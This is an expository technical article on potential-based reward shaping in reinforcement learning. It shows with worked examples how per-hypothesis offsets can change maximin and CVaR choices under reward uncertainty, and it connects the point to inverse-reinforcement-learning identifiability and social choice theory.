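# Potential-based reward shaping and worst-case comparison of reward hypotheses

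## Background: uncertain rewards, potential-based shaping and cautious planning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. A designer writes the reward function or an algorithm infers it from human behaviour, and either way it may differ from what the designer wanted. One response is to give the agent several candidate reward functions and have it choose behaviour that does tolerably well even under the least favourable one. Potential-based reward shaping, an older and separate idea, adds terms to a reward function that can speed up learning without changing the best behaviour. The two ideas interact because a term that leaves the best behaviour unchanged under any single reward can still change how the candidates compare with one another.

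### Decision processes and the value of a policy

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a, a reward R(s, a, s') for each transition, and a start-state distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the model this way for finitely many states and actions.

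A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Running it produces a sequence of states and actions, and the discounted return of that sequence is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy value J(π) is the expected discounted return, averaged over start states. An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

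A delivery robot stands at a garden gate and has to reach the house. It can cross the lawn in two steps or follow the path in three. Arriving at the house earns 10, and every other transition earns 0. The house is a terminal state, where the robot stays forever and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, crossing the lawn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the 10 comes on the second transition, and following the path is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If the robot started half the time at the gate and half the time in the street, one step before the gate, the lawn policy would be worth 9 from the gate and 8.1 from the street, so J would be 8.55. From here on, the robot always starts at the gate.

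### Why an agent might hold several reward hypotheses

Suppose the designer only ever tested the robot in paved gardens, so the reward function has no term for lawns. The designer may not mind the robot crossing a lawn, or may mind a lot but never have thought of it. Each possibility is a reward hypothesis, a candidate Rᵢ for the reward the designer intended, and Jᵢ(π) is the value of policy π under it. Let R₁ be the reward above, and let R₂ be the same except that stepping onto the lawn subtracts 5 from the reward. Under R₂ the lawn policy is worth −5 + 9 = 4, while the path policy is still worth 8.1.

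Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a method on this situation. In their example an engineer trains a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, for which the written reward gives an arbitrary number. They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and read that evidence in the light of the environments the engineer had in mind. Their assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by the designer's true standard, in the training environment. Bayes' rule turns this assumption into a posterior, a probability for each hypothesis after taking account of the evidence:

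P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w lists the weights that a hypothesis puts on features such as "steps on lava", and P(w) is the probability of w before the evidence. The vector φ holds the average feature counts of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β represents how competent the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. If no training environment contained a lawn, the lawn count is zero whatever the designer wrote, so the evidence cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the odds of R₁ to R₂ stay at their prior value, say 0.9 to 0.1.

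In the lava experiments, a robot that optimized the reward as written drove through the lava, while one that used the posterior over reward functions to plan cautiously went around it.

Demonstrations are another source of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms infer which rewards would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) works with posteriors from both kinds of evidence. In practice, such a posterior is usually a list of sampled reward functions R₁, …, R_N with probability 1/N each, and a planner needs only this list. The hypotheses differ only in their rewards, and the agent knows the transition probabilities. Most work on robust decision processes instead treats the transitions as uncertain.

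### Changes to a reward that leave the best policy alone

Many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. The simplest case is an affine transformation, which multiplies a reward by a positive number and adds a constant. Grand-Clément notes that this does not change the set of optimal policies. Adding a constant b to every transition adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, as long as the constant keeps accruing after the robot reaches the house. If it stopped there, a bonus of 2 per step would bring the lawn policy to 12.8 and the path policy to 13.52, so the path policy would have the higher value only because it takes longer.

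Bonuses that depend on the state are riskier still. Designers add them because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives a learner little feedback along the way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a well-known failure that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

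Potential-based shaping repairs this by charging for every retreat. Choose a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and replace the reward by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Moving to a state of higher potential usually brings a bonus and moving back a loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves optimal policies: whatever the potential, the transition probabilities and the original reward, a policy is optimal for R' exactly when it is optimal for R. (According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, outside reinforcement learning's usual vocabulary of bonuses and learners.)

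The 1999 theorem also has a converse, which Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) state in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, which extends the theorem to several players. For a single agent, if an added term is not potential-based, there may exist transition probabilities and an original reward for which the term changes the optimal policy. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular environment. A bonus of 1 for stepping from the lawn to the house is not potential-based, yet under R₁ it only widens the lawn policy's lead, from 9 against 8.1 to 9.9 against 8.1. In a garden where the lawn carries a penalty of 1.5, the same bonus lifts the lawn policy from 7.5 to 8.4 and reverses the ranking. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise interprets the converse to mean that no other form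 is safe for all transition dynamics, though some are safe under further assumptions.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that even if the designer knows certain transitions are impossible, potential-based terms with a bounded potential remain the only universally safe additions, as long as different actions could still lead to different next states. Full knowledge of the environment admits a wider class.

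### What shaping does to the value of a policy

The proof of the harmless half is short, and the quantity it produces matters more here than the theorem does. Follow one sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes. Every intermediate state cancels in this way, and after n steps the sum is

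γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as it must be when there are finitely many states, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. (At a fixed finite horizon it does not vanish, and it depends on where the policy has ended up.) Over an infinite horizon only −Φ(s₀) remains. Taking the expectation over start states gives

J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The policy does not affect the start state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount. For hypothesis i with potential Φᵢ, that amount is the offset cᵢ = E[Φᵢ(s₀)].

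To check the cancellation in the garden, we can give the gate a potential of 3, the lawn 6, the two stretches of path 1 and 2, and the house 0, the usual convention for a terminal state. On the lawn route, the shaping terms are 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 and then −6, which discounts to −5.4, for a total of −3. On the path, they are −2.1, 0.8 and −2, and the discounted total is also −2.1 + 0.72 − 1.62 = −3. Under R₁, the values of the two routes fall from 9 and 8.1 to 6 and 5.1, so the gap between them stays at 0.9. Since the identity holds for every policy, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen points out. If a designer set Φ to the optimal value of each state, the optimal value under the shaped reward would be zero everywhere.

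A demonstrator's behaviour does not reveal whether the reward has been shaped. A common model of an imperfect demonstrator is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its advantage, which is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both values, so the advantage and the behaviour stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data from such a demonstrator determines the reward only up to potential shaping and one further change, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward fixed. Of these two changes, only shaping affects policy values.

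Designed rewards leave a similar gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a fixed vector φ₀ to the features in the training environment does not change their posterior. This addition shifts every trajectory's return under hypothesis w by w·φ₀, an amount that depends on the hypothesis.

Other kinds of data can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare whole trajectories and their errors follow a Boltzmann model, shaping stays hidden only when its potential is equal at all start states. With a single start state, every potential meets this condition, so all shaping stays hidden. Comparisons between fragments of trajectories, including single transitions and empty fragments, would in principle determine the reward of every possible transition. This requires infinite data and human errors that follow the assumed formula exactly, which is unlikely with real annotators.

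### Three ways to choose under several hypotheses

The garden gives each policy two values, one for each hypothesis:

| | Probability | Cross the lawn | Follow the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁: the lawn does not matter | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| R₂: stepping on the lawn costs 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 8.1 |

A risk-neutral agent maximises the posterior mean, Σᵢ pᵢJᵢ(π), where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. The lawn policy's mean is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, which is higher than the path policy's 8.1. Because policy values are linear in the reward, maximising this mean is the same as averaging the hypotheses into one reward function and planning with it.

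Maximin looks only at the worst case. It chooses the policy whose lowest value across the hypotheses is highest:

max over π of minᵢ Jᵢ(π).

Now the lawn policy scores 4 and the path policy 8.1, so the robot takes the path. The probabilities only determine which hypotheses are on the list, so the robot would make the same choice if R₂ had a probability of one in a million. Brown and colleagues object to maximin for this reason. An agent that treats every unfamiliar patch of red floor as possible lava will be safe but not very useful, while one that follows the mean may risk a disaster that it considers unlikely.

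Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and here the outcomes are the values of one policy under the different hypotheses. With α as the confidence level, the worst fraction is 1 − α, and Brown and colleagues use a formula that also works for a finite list of hypotheses:

CVaR_α(π) = max over σ of { σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − Jᵢ(π)) }.

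The sum measures how far the policy falls short of the cut-off σ on average. At α = 0.8, the objective averages over the worst fifth of the probability. For the lawn policy, half of that fifth comes from R₂ and half from R₁, so the CVaR is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The path policy scores higher, at 8.1. At α = 0, CVaR equals the posterior mean. When the worst fraction, 1 − α, is no larger than the probability of the worst hypothesis, CVaR equals the minimum. In the garden example, the lawn policy scores higher than the path policy when the worst fraction exceeds about 56 per cent.

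CVaR is also easier to optimise than value at risk, which is a low quantile of the outcomes. Optimising a policy for value at risk is NP-hard, and value at risk doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below that quantile are. Brown and colleagues turn the CVaR problem into a linear program solvable in polynomial time, and add a parameter that sets the balance between CVaR and the mean.

Recent work on language models uses a smoother form of caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a posterior over the reward r of a given response. An imagined adversary may tilt this posterior towards low rewards, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from the original. The resulting effective reward is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where β scales the penalty. It never exceeds the posterior mean, and as β decreases it moves from near that mean towards the lowest plausible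 rewards.

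## How shaping one hypothesis changes the cautious choice

Under any single hypothesis, potential-based shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same offset. An agent with several hypotheses may face a different offset under each, since nothing forces two candidate rewards to share a potential. If hypothesis i carries shaping with the potential Φᵢ, the agent compares policies by

Jᵢ(π) − cᵢ, with cᵢ = E[Φᵢ(s₀)],

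where it would otherwise have used Jᵢ(π). The posterior mean becomes Σᵢ pᵢJᵢ(π) − Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ. The second sum is the same for every policy, so a risk-neutral agent ranks policies exactly as before.

Maximin now selects the policy with the highest minᵢ [Jᵢ(π) − cᵢ]. If all the offsets are equal, this minimum shifts by the same amount for every policy, and the ranking stays the same. Unequal offsets help determine which hypothesis is worst for each policy, so they can change the ranking.

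### Three routes and one shaped reward

An agent in state s₀ has three routes. Each is a single step that gives a reward and leads to an absorbing state, where the agent stays and receives no further reward. Two reward hypotheses, R₁ and R₂, are equally likely. Route A gives 10 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, route B gives 0 under R₁ and 10 under R₂, and the safe route S gives 6 under both.

Suppose that R₁ is shaped with a potential of 8 at s₀ and 0 everywhere else, and that R₂ is unchanged. Every route starts at s₀ and ends in a state with potential 0, so shaping adds γ × 0 − 8 = −8 to each route's return under R₁.

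| Route | Values before (R₁, R₂) | Mean | Worst case | Values after (R₁, R₂) | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | −8, 10 | 1 | −8 |
| S | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | −2, 6 | 2 | −2 |

Before the shaping, S has both the best mean and the best worst case. Afterwards, S still has the best mean, but A is the best single route under maximin. The shaping doesn't change the differences in R₁ that affect behaviour, so A still scores 4 more than S, and S 6 more than B. Yet if R₂ is correct, the cautious agent now earns 0 when it could have earned 6.

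An agent that may randomise can do a little better in the worst case than by always taking A. If it takes A with probability a and S otherwise, its value after the shaping is 2a − 2(1 − a) = 4a − 2 under R₁ and 6(1 − a) under R₂. The first value rises with a and the second falls, so the worst case is highest where they are equal, at a = 0.8, which gives 1.2 under both. Mixing in some of B cannot improve on this. If we weight R₁ by 0.6 and R₂ by 0.4, A and S each average 1.2 and B averages −0.8, so no mixture of routes can average more than 1.2, and a mixture's worst case is never higher than its average.

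By the same calculation, if R₁ has an offset c between 0 and 10, the optimal probability of A is c/10. An agent that randomises therefore responds to even a small offset, while one that must choose a single route stays with S until c passes 6, then switches to A. Negative offsets move both agents towards B in the same way.

Shaping can also stop a maximin robot from making the cautious choice. In the garden, the robot followed the path because crossing the lawn was worth only 4 if the designer minded about the lawn. Shaping that hypothesis with a potential of −5 at the gate and 0 elsewhere raises its values by 5, to 9 for the lawn and 13.1 for the path. The worst case is now 9 for the lawn policy and 8.1 for the path policy, so the robot crosses the lawn. Yet under the shaped hypothesis, the path is still worth 4.1 more than the lawn, as it was before shaping.

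### Which policies the offsets can select

A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it under every hypothesis. With finitely many hypotheses, a policy is maximin-optimal for some choice of offsets if and only if it is weakly Pareto-optimal.

Any weakly Pareto-optimal policy π° is maximin-optimal when the offsets are its own values, cᵢ = Jᵢ(π°). After the shift, π° is worth 0 under every hypothesis, so its worst case is 0. A policy with a better worst case would be worth more than 0 under every hypothesis after the shift, so it would beat π° under every hypothesis before the shift. No policy does this, because π° is weakly Pareto-optimal. Shaping can always produce these offsets by setting Φᵢ to cᵢ at every start state and 0 elsewhere.

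For the other direction, suppose that π′ beats π under every hypothesis. Subtracting cᵢ from both sides leaves π′ ahead under each. Let k be the hypothesis under which the shifted value of π′ is lowest. Then

minᵢ [Jᵢ(π′) − cᵢ] = Jₖ(π′) − cₖ > Jₖ(π) − cₖ ≥ minᵢ [Jᵢ(π) − cᵢ],

so π is not maximin-optimal, whatever the offsets. This argument needs a lowest value to exist, which is why the number of hypotheses has to be finite. With hypotheses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, π′ might beat π by 1/i under hypothesis i. If π is worth 0 under all of them, the greatest lower bound is 0 for both policies, and maximin can't tell them apart.

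In the three-route example, the weakly Pareto-optimal policies are the mixtures of A with S and of B with S. Offsets can lead the agent to any of these, including A alone (with an offset of 10 or more on R₁) and B alone. No offsets can lead it to a coin toss between A and B, because the coin toss is worth 5 under each hypothesis and S is worth 6.

Some weakly Pareto-optimal policies are wasteful. For example, a fourth route worth 10 under R₁ and −5 under R₂ would be weakly Pareto-optimal, because no policy earns more than 10 under R₁ and so none can beat it under both hypotheses. Yet A also earns 10 under R₁ and does better under R₂. Offsets can make the fourth route maximin-optimal only in a tie with A, and a sensible tie-breaking rule would discard it.

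Offsets can still lead a maximin agent to a wide range of policies. The best policy under any single hypothesis is weakly Pareto-optimal, because no other policy does better under that hypothesis. Suitable offsets can therefore make a maximin agent maximise whichever hypothesis has the largest offset. If the agent may randomise, the combinations of values it can reach form a convex set, and every weakly Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted average of the hypotheses. Choosing the offsets freely then gives a maximin agent the same range of policies that choosing the probabilities freely gives a risk-neutral one. For example, a risk-neutral agent picks A once the probability of R₁ exceeds 0.6, and a maximin agent does so once the offset of R₁ reaches 10. Letting an arbitrary term in the reward code set the offsets is therefore much like letting it set the probabilities, which few people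 would do.

Multi-objective optimisation has a closely related result. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes Wierzbicki's achievement scalarising function, which measures how far each objective falls short of a reference point and minimises the largest shortfall. When every objective is on the same scale, this is maximin with the reference point as the list of offsets. The function also adds a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls, which removes wasteful ties like the one above. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) relates the solutions of such problems, known as Chebyshev scalarisations, to the weakly optimal points. In these methods a decision-maker chooses the reference point to express what they hope to achieve, whereas under unknown shaping the agent has a reference point that nobody chose.

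### How an offset fills the tail

CVaR averages over the worst fraction 1 − α of the probability, so an offset matters to it by moving a hypothesis into or out of that fraction. Suppose hypothesis k has such a large offset that it is the worst hypothesis for every policy. This happens when cₖ − cᵢ is at least as large as Jₖ(π) − Jᵢ(π) for every policy π and every other hypothesis i. If in addition pₖ is at least 1 − α, hypothesis k fills the whole tail:

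CVaR_α(π) = Jₖ(π) − cₖ.

The agent then maximises Jₖ and ignores everything else it believes possible.

If pₖ is smaller than 1 − α, hypothesis k takes up a share pₖ/(1 − α) of the tail, and the worst of the other hypotheses fill the rest. This cap on its weight is an advantage over maximin. In a CVaR over the worst 5 per cent, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million has a weight of at most one in 50,000, however large its offset. The cap protects less well when many hypotheses have large offsets. With 2,000 equally likely samples, the worst 5 per cent is 100 samples, and any 100 with large enough offsets would fill the tail.

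Both effects show up with the three routes. Without shaping, S has the highest CVaR at every worst fraction. With the offset of 8 on R₁, A has a higher CVaR than S whenever the worst fraction is below three quarters. An offset of 10 or more puts R₁ in the tail for every route, and A then wins for worst fractions up to five sixths. Raising the offset further has no effect, since R₁ already has all the weight its probability allows.

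The connection with probabilities is exact for the smoother objective from work on language models, −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. When this objective is applied to policy values, subtracting cᵢ from the value under each hypothesis i is equivalent to multiplying that hypothesis's probability by exp(cᵢ/β) and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. With β = 2, the offset of 8 changes even odds between R₁ and R₂ to about 55 to 1.

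An experiment by Brown and colleagues shows that giving each reward hypothesis its own offset can change the cautious choice. Their agent had to cross a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs, after seeing one demonstration that stayed on white. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and optimised CVaR over the worst 5 per cent. The agent took a shortcut through a red cell when they used the policy's value under each sample, but avoided red altogether when they subtracted the demonstrator's value under the same sample. The demonstrator's value is constant for each sampled reward, so subtracting it amounts to adding an offset to each hypothesis.

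### Why behaviour does not settle the offsets

Evidence from the designer's behaviour cannot determine the offsets, because shaping does not change the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. A demonstrator who follows R₁ and weights each route by the exponential of its value (the softmax rule) takes A about 98.2 per cent of the time, S about 1.8 per cent and B almost never. Shaping multiplies all three weights by e⁻⁸, so the percentages stay the same, and a record of choices of any length is equally likely under R₁ and the shaped R₁.

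*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves the general version for maximum-entropy demonstrators, who maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If a reward and matching continuation values satisfy the model's equations, then adding a shaping term to the reward produces another reward that satisfies them, with the same policy and the same likelihood. The likelihood is therefore flat along a subspace of rewards, with one direction for every way of varying the potential. One perfect fit is the logarithm of the probability of each action, so the fitted numbers need not resemble anything in the demonstrator's head.

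When the likelihood is flat over a hypothesis's offset, a Bayesian agent's uncertainty about that offset depends on its prior. Once the data has fixed the differences between policies under the hypothesis, the remaining uncertainty about the offset is the prior uncertainty given those differences. More demonstrations make the estimates of the differences more precise but provide no direct information about the offset.

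If the algorithm's designer restricts rewards to a family, such as weighted sums of a few features, this may rule out most shaping, and the choice of features then determines the offsets. Either way, the agent's cautious choice depends on a modelling decision that was probably made for convenience.

Economists often resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, at zero. If A is the anchor, the values of A, B and S become 0, −10 and −4 under R₁ and 0, 10 and 6 under R₂, so maximin picks A. Likewise, it picks B if B is the anchor and S if S is. As in the Pareto proof, giving a route the value 0 under every hypothesis sets the offsets to that route's own values. Maximin also picks S if the three rewards are instead made to sum to zero. None of these conventions changes how either hypothesis ranks the routes or how well it fits the data.

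Skalse and colleagues work out what several other kinds of evidence leave open, and their results help to show what sort of information is missing:

- A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals less than a softmax one. Their reward could be any of those that make the same actions optimal, which leaves the offset open and also many of the gaps between inferior policies.
- Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, up to a positive scale. Shaping with an equal potential at all start states stays hidden, so the offset does too.
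- Being told the exact return of every trajectory leaves only shaping whose potential is zero at the start states. That fixes the offset at zero relative to the true reward.

Comparisons between complete courses of action cannot determine the offset, because it is an absolute level. Once the differences are known, a single number for each hypothesis would determine it, such as the true value of one policy under that hypothesis. It is hard to see how anything a human says or does could supply that number, unless the reward is in units that have their own meaning, like money.

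Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments, which narrows the ambiguity but cannot remove all of it. Adding the same constant to every reward shifts the values but leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment where rewards continue forever, whatever the transitions and discount factor.

The same gap appears in more general settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. For a fixed start distribution and fixed transitions, the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that the demonstrator never brings about. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents that discount the future non-exponentially, as humans seem to. The formula for shaping changes with the discounting, but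 some form of shaping remains, because adding the same number to the value of every action in a state doesn't change a softmax policy.

Most of this literature treats the gap as harmless, which is correct for its purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and changes that preserve the expected reward of each action. They therefore call the ambiguity left by a softmax demonstrator "unproblematic", provided the model of the demonstrator is right and the environment stays the same. The 2025 paper similarly proves that all rewards that fit a demonstrator give the same difference in value between any two policies.

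These guarantees apply to each reward separately. In the three-route example, every hypothesis could meet them perfectly, and the maximin agent's choice between A and S would still depend on which of the equally good versions of R₁ it used.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) also makes this assumption in worst-case planning, maximising the worst return over a set of plausible rewards. It sets the offset to zero "without loss of generality", by giving all episodes a common start state and requiring the potential to be zero there. This loses nothing for a single reward, but for a set of rewards it prevents only further shaping from moving the offsets and keeps those the rewards already had. An agent given the shaped R₁ and the original R₂ will therefore still choose A, even if it follows the convention from then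 on.

### Constant shifts, and where the states begin to matter

The simplest way to give a hypothesis an offset is to add a constant b to all its rewards. When γ is below 1, this is a special case of shaping. Let the potential be −b/(1 − γ) in every state. The shaping term is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ) × b/(1 − γ) = b

on every transition, and the offset is −b/(1 − γ).

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) also treats constant shifts as a special case of shaping, and concludes that the absolute level of a value has no meaning for control. To test this, the researchers modified PPO, a standard learning algorithm, by replacing the part that estimates each state's value with one that learns only differences in value between states. The modified version scored higher than ordinary PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games. This is good evidence that an agent with one reward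 doesn't need levels, but a maximin agent with two rewards does, because it has to compare 2 under one reward with 6 under the other.

It may seem, then, that shaping adds nothing to an old problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility determines a person's utilities only up to a positive scale and an added constant, and anyone who compares the utilities of two people has to fix both somehow. Skalse and colleagues show that the added constant corresponds to shaping with an equal potential at all start states. From a single start state every potential is of this kind. For values over an infinite horizon, shaping then acts as a single number, Φᵢ(s₀), and the rest of the potential has no effect. With γ = 0.9, the potential of 8 in the three-route example changes the routes' values exactly as a charge of 0.8 per step would, as long as the charge continues for ever in the absorbing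 states. (The scale is a separate matter. Multiplying a hypothesis by a positive number changes the posterior mean as well, as if its probability had changed.)

The offset is the potential of the state where the agent is planning, so it can differ if the agent can begin in several states or stops halfway to plan again. If the comparison ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦᵢ(sₙ) remains, and shaping no longer shifts every policy's value by the same amount.

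Choosing the worst hypothesis separately at each time step breaks the cancellation, because the potential added under one hypothesis may never be subtracted if a different hypothesis is the worst at the next step. And if the agent considers only rewards whose norm is below some limit, the limit may admit R₁ but exclude a shaped copy that ranks all policies in the same order.

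## The view that reward levels are meaningful and can be compared as they stand

One response is that offsets are not a problem, because a reward hypothesis describes how well things will turn out as well as which policies are better. On this view, the agent should use Jᵢ(π) without adjustment. Two hypotheses that differ only by an offset rank policies the same way but describe different situations. If someone shapes R₁ and a maximin agent then leaves the safe route for A, the error is in the input, which gave the agent false information about R₁.

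### Rewards with a natural zero

The view is most convincing when the reward measures a quantity such as money spent, litres spilled or tasks failed. Each of these has a zero that doesn't depend on a modelling choice and a unit that is the same under every hypothesis.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a factory whose machines pass through four stages of wear. At each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Both costs are uncertain, and the risk of a very large cost from doing nothing grows as a machine ages. Across 2,000 sampled cost functions, the policy with the best mean never replaces parts. The policy with the best CVaR over the worst 1 per cent sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. If the costs are in money, shaping one of these samples would add charges and refunds that the factory never pays or receives, and anyone with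 access to the accounts could find the error.

Some users also need an absolute guarantee. An owner who could survive a loss of one million but not two needs a policy that keeps the loss below two million under every hypothesis. Knowing that one policy loses less than another doesn't establish that either stays below that limit.

The agent in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers every reward under which an expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible value, and maximises the lowest value over that set. In the paper's example, an expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards fit the demonstration, so the agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90.

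To find such policies in larger problems, they have the agent play repeatedly against an imagined adversary. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past rewards plus random noise, and the adversary finds the worst reward for the agent's past policies, also with noise. After T rounds, a random choice among the agent's policies comes within a constant times 1/√T of the maximin value, with high probability. The algorithm is called follow-the-perturbed-leader, so Brown and colleagues label the method FPL-IRL. They describe it as focusing on absolute performance.

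The guarantee of 90 depends on the accuracy of the reward levels. If the first reward has an offset above 20, the bottom route's worst case falls below 70 and the agent takes the top route. The agent cannot detect such an offset from the demonstration.

### Uncertainty sets around a trusted reward

Most work on reward-robust reinforcement learning starts from a base reward R₀ and plans for the worst reward in an uncertainty set around it. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) describes this set as typically reflecting confidence in an estimated model. It also proves that many familiar algorithms that penalise a policy for being too predictable, or use a similar regulariser, solve a reward-robust problem for some such set. Worst-case planning over absolute reward values is therefore more common than the number of methods called "robust" suggests.

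A base reward R₀ limits the possible offsets. If every reward in the set is within α of R₀ on every transition, then each policy's value under any of these rewards is within α/(1 − γ) of its value under R₀, so shaping that stays inside the set cannot produce a larger offset. With α = 0.1, the limit is 1 when γ = 0.9 and 10 when γ = 0.99. Whether that is small depends on how much the policies differ in value.

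The set will usually contain some rewards that differ only by shaping. Liu and colleagues prove, in their paper on behaviour-discriminative shaping, that a set containing a reward and all sufficiently close rewards also contains shaped copies of that reward.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, derive what the worst case does to a policy. For a ball of radius α around R₀ in the p-norm, the worst-case value is

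J₀(π) − α‖d_π‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where J₀(π) is the value under R₀ and d_π lists the discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. If α limits the change on each transition separately, then p is infinite and q is 1. The discounted visits always sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty is the same for every policy. The worst reward in the set is simply R₀ with α subtracted everywhere, which is a shaped copy of R₀.

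In the garden, this can make the cautious robot cross the lawn. Take R₁, under which the lawn doesn't matter, as the base reward and set α = 5. The set now includes R₂, under which stepping on the lawn reduces the reward by 5. But it also includes a reward that is 5 lower than R₁ at every step for ever. This is the worst case for both policies, and it lowers both returns by 50, to −41 for the lawn and −41.9 for the path, so the robot crosses the lawn. If it had considered only R₁ and R₂, it would have taken the path. The extra hypothesis changes the robot's choice even though it doesn't distinguish the lawn from the path.

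With a Euclidean ball (p = 2), the penalty does depend on the policy, and the robot prefers the path once α exceeds about 1.2. Oddly, this is because the robot reaches the house later by the path, so its discounted visits are less concentrated there and the adversary does less damage by lowering the reward at the house.

Trusting particular numbers helps more than believing that R₀ is roughly right overall. If the designer is sure of every reward except the one for stepping on the lawn, the path is worth 8.1 under every hypothesis. The hypotheses' levels are then comparable, and maximin gives the sensible answer.

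Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume such agreement. Their agent has a proxy reward and plans for the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation with it on the states and actions visited by a known policy. These candidate rewards must also all have the same mean M and standard deviation V under that policy. They show that the values of M and V don't affect which policy is best, and set them to 0 and 1. This is correct as long as all candidates share the same M and V. If some candidates could have a lower M than others, those candidates would be the worst case more often.

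### What maximin has to assume

Social choice theory has studied the same problem with people in place of hypotheses. A rule for ranking policies takes the values J₁, …, Jₙ and produces one ordering, much as a rule for social decisions combines the welfare of n people. Amartya Sen showed around 1970 that the choice of rule depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful. d'Aspremont and Gevers, in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, review the axioms that express this. Each axiom specifies changes to the numbers that must leave the ranking alone. Translated to reward hypotheses, with a and every aᵢ positive, the main ones are:

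| Assumption | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Meaning for offsets and scales | Maximin | CVaR | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio scale | Jᵢ → aJᵢ | One scale, no offsets | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full comparability | Jᵢ → aJᵢ + b | One scale, equal offsets | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Level comparability | Jᵢ → g(Jᵢ), with the same increasing g for all | Equal offsets, and any common distortion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
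| Unit comparability | Jᵢ → aJᵢ + bᵢ | One scale, any offsets | Fails | Fails | Passes |
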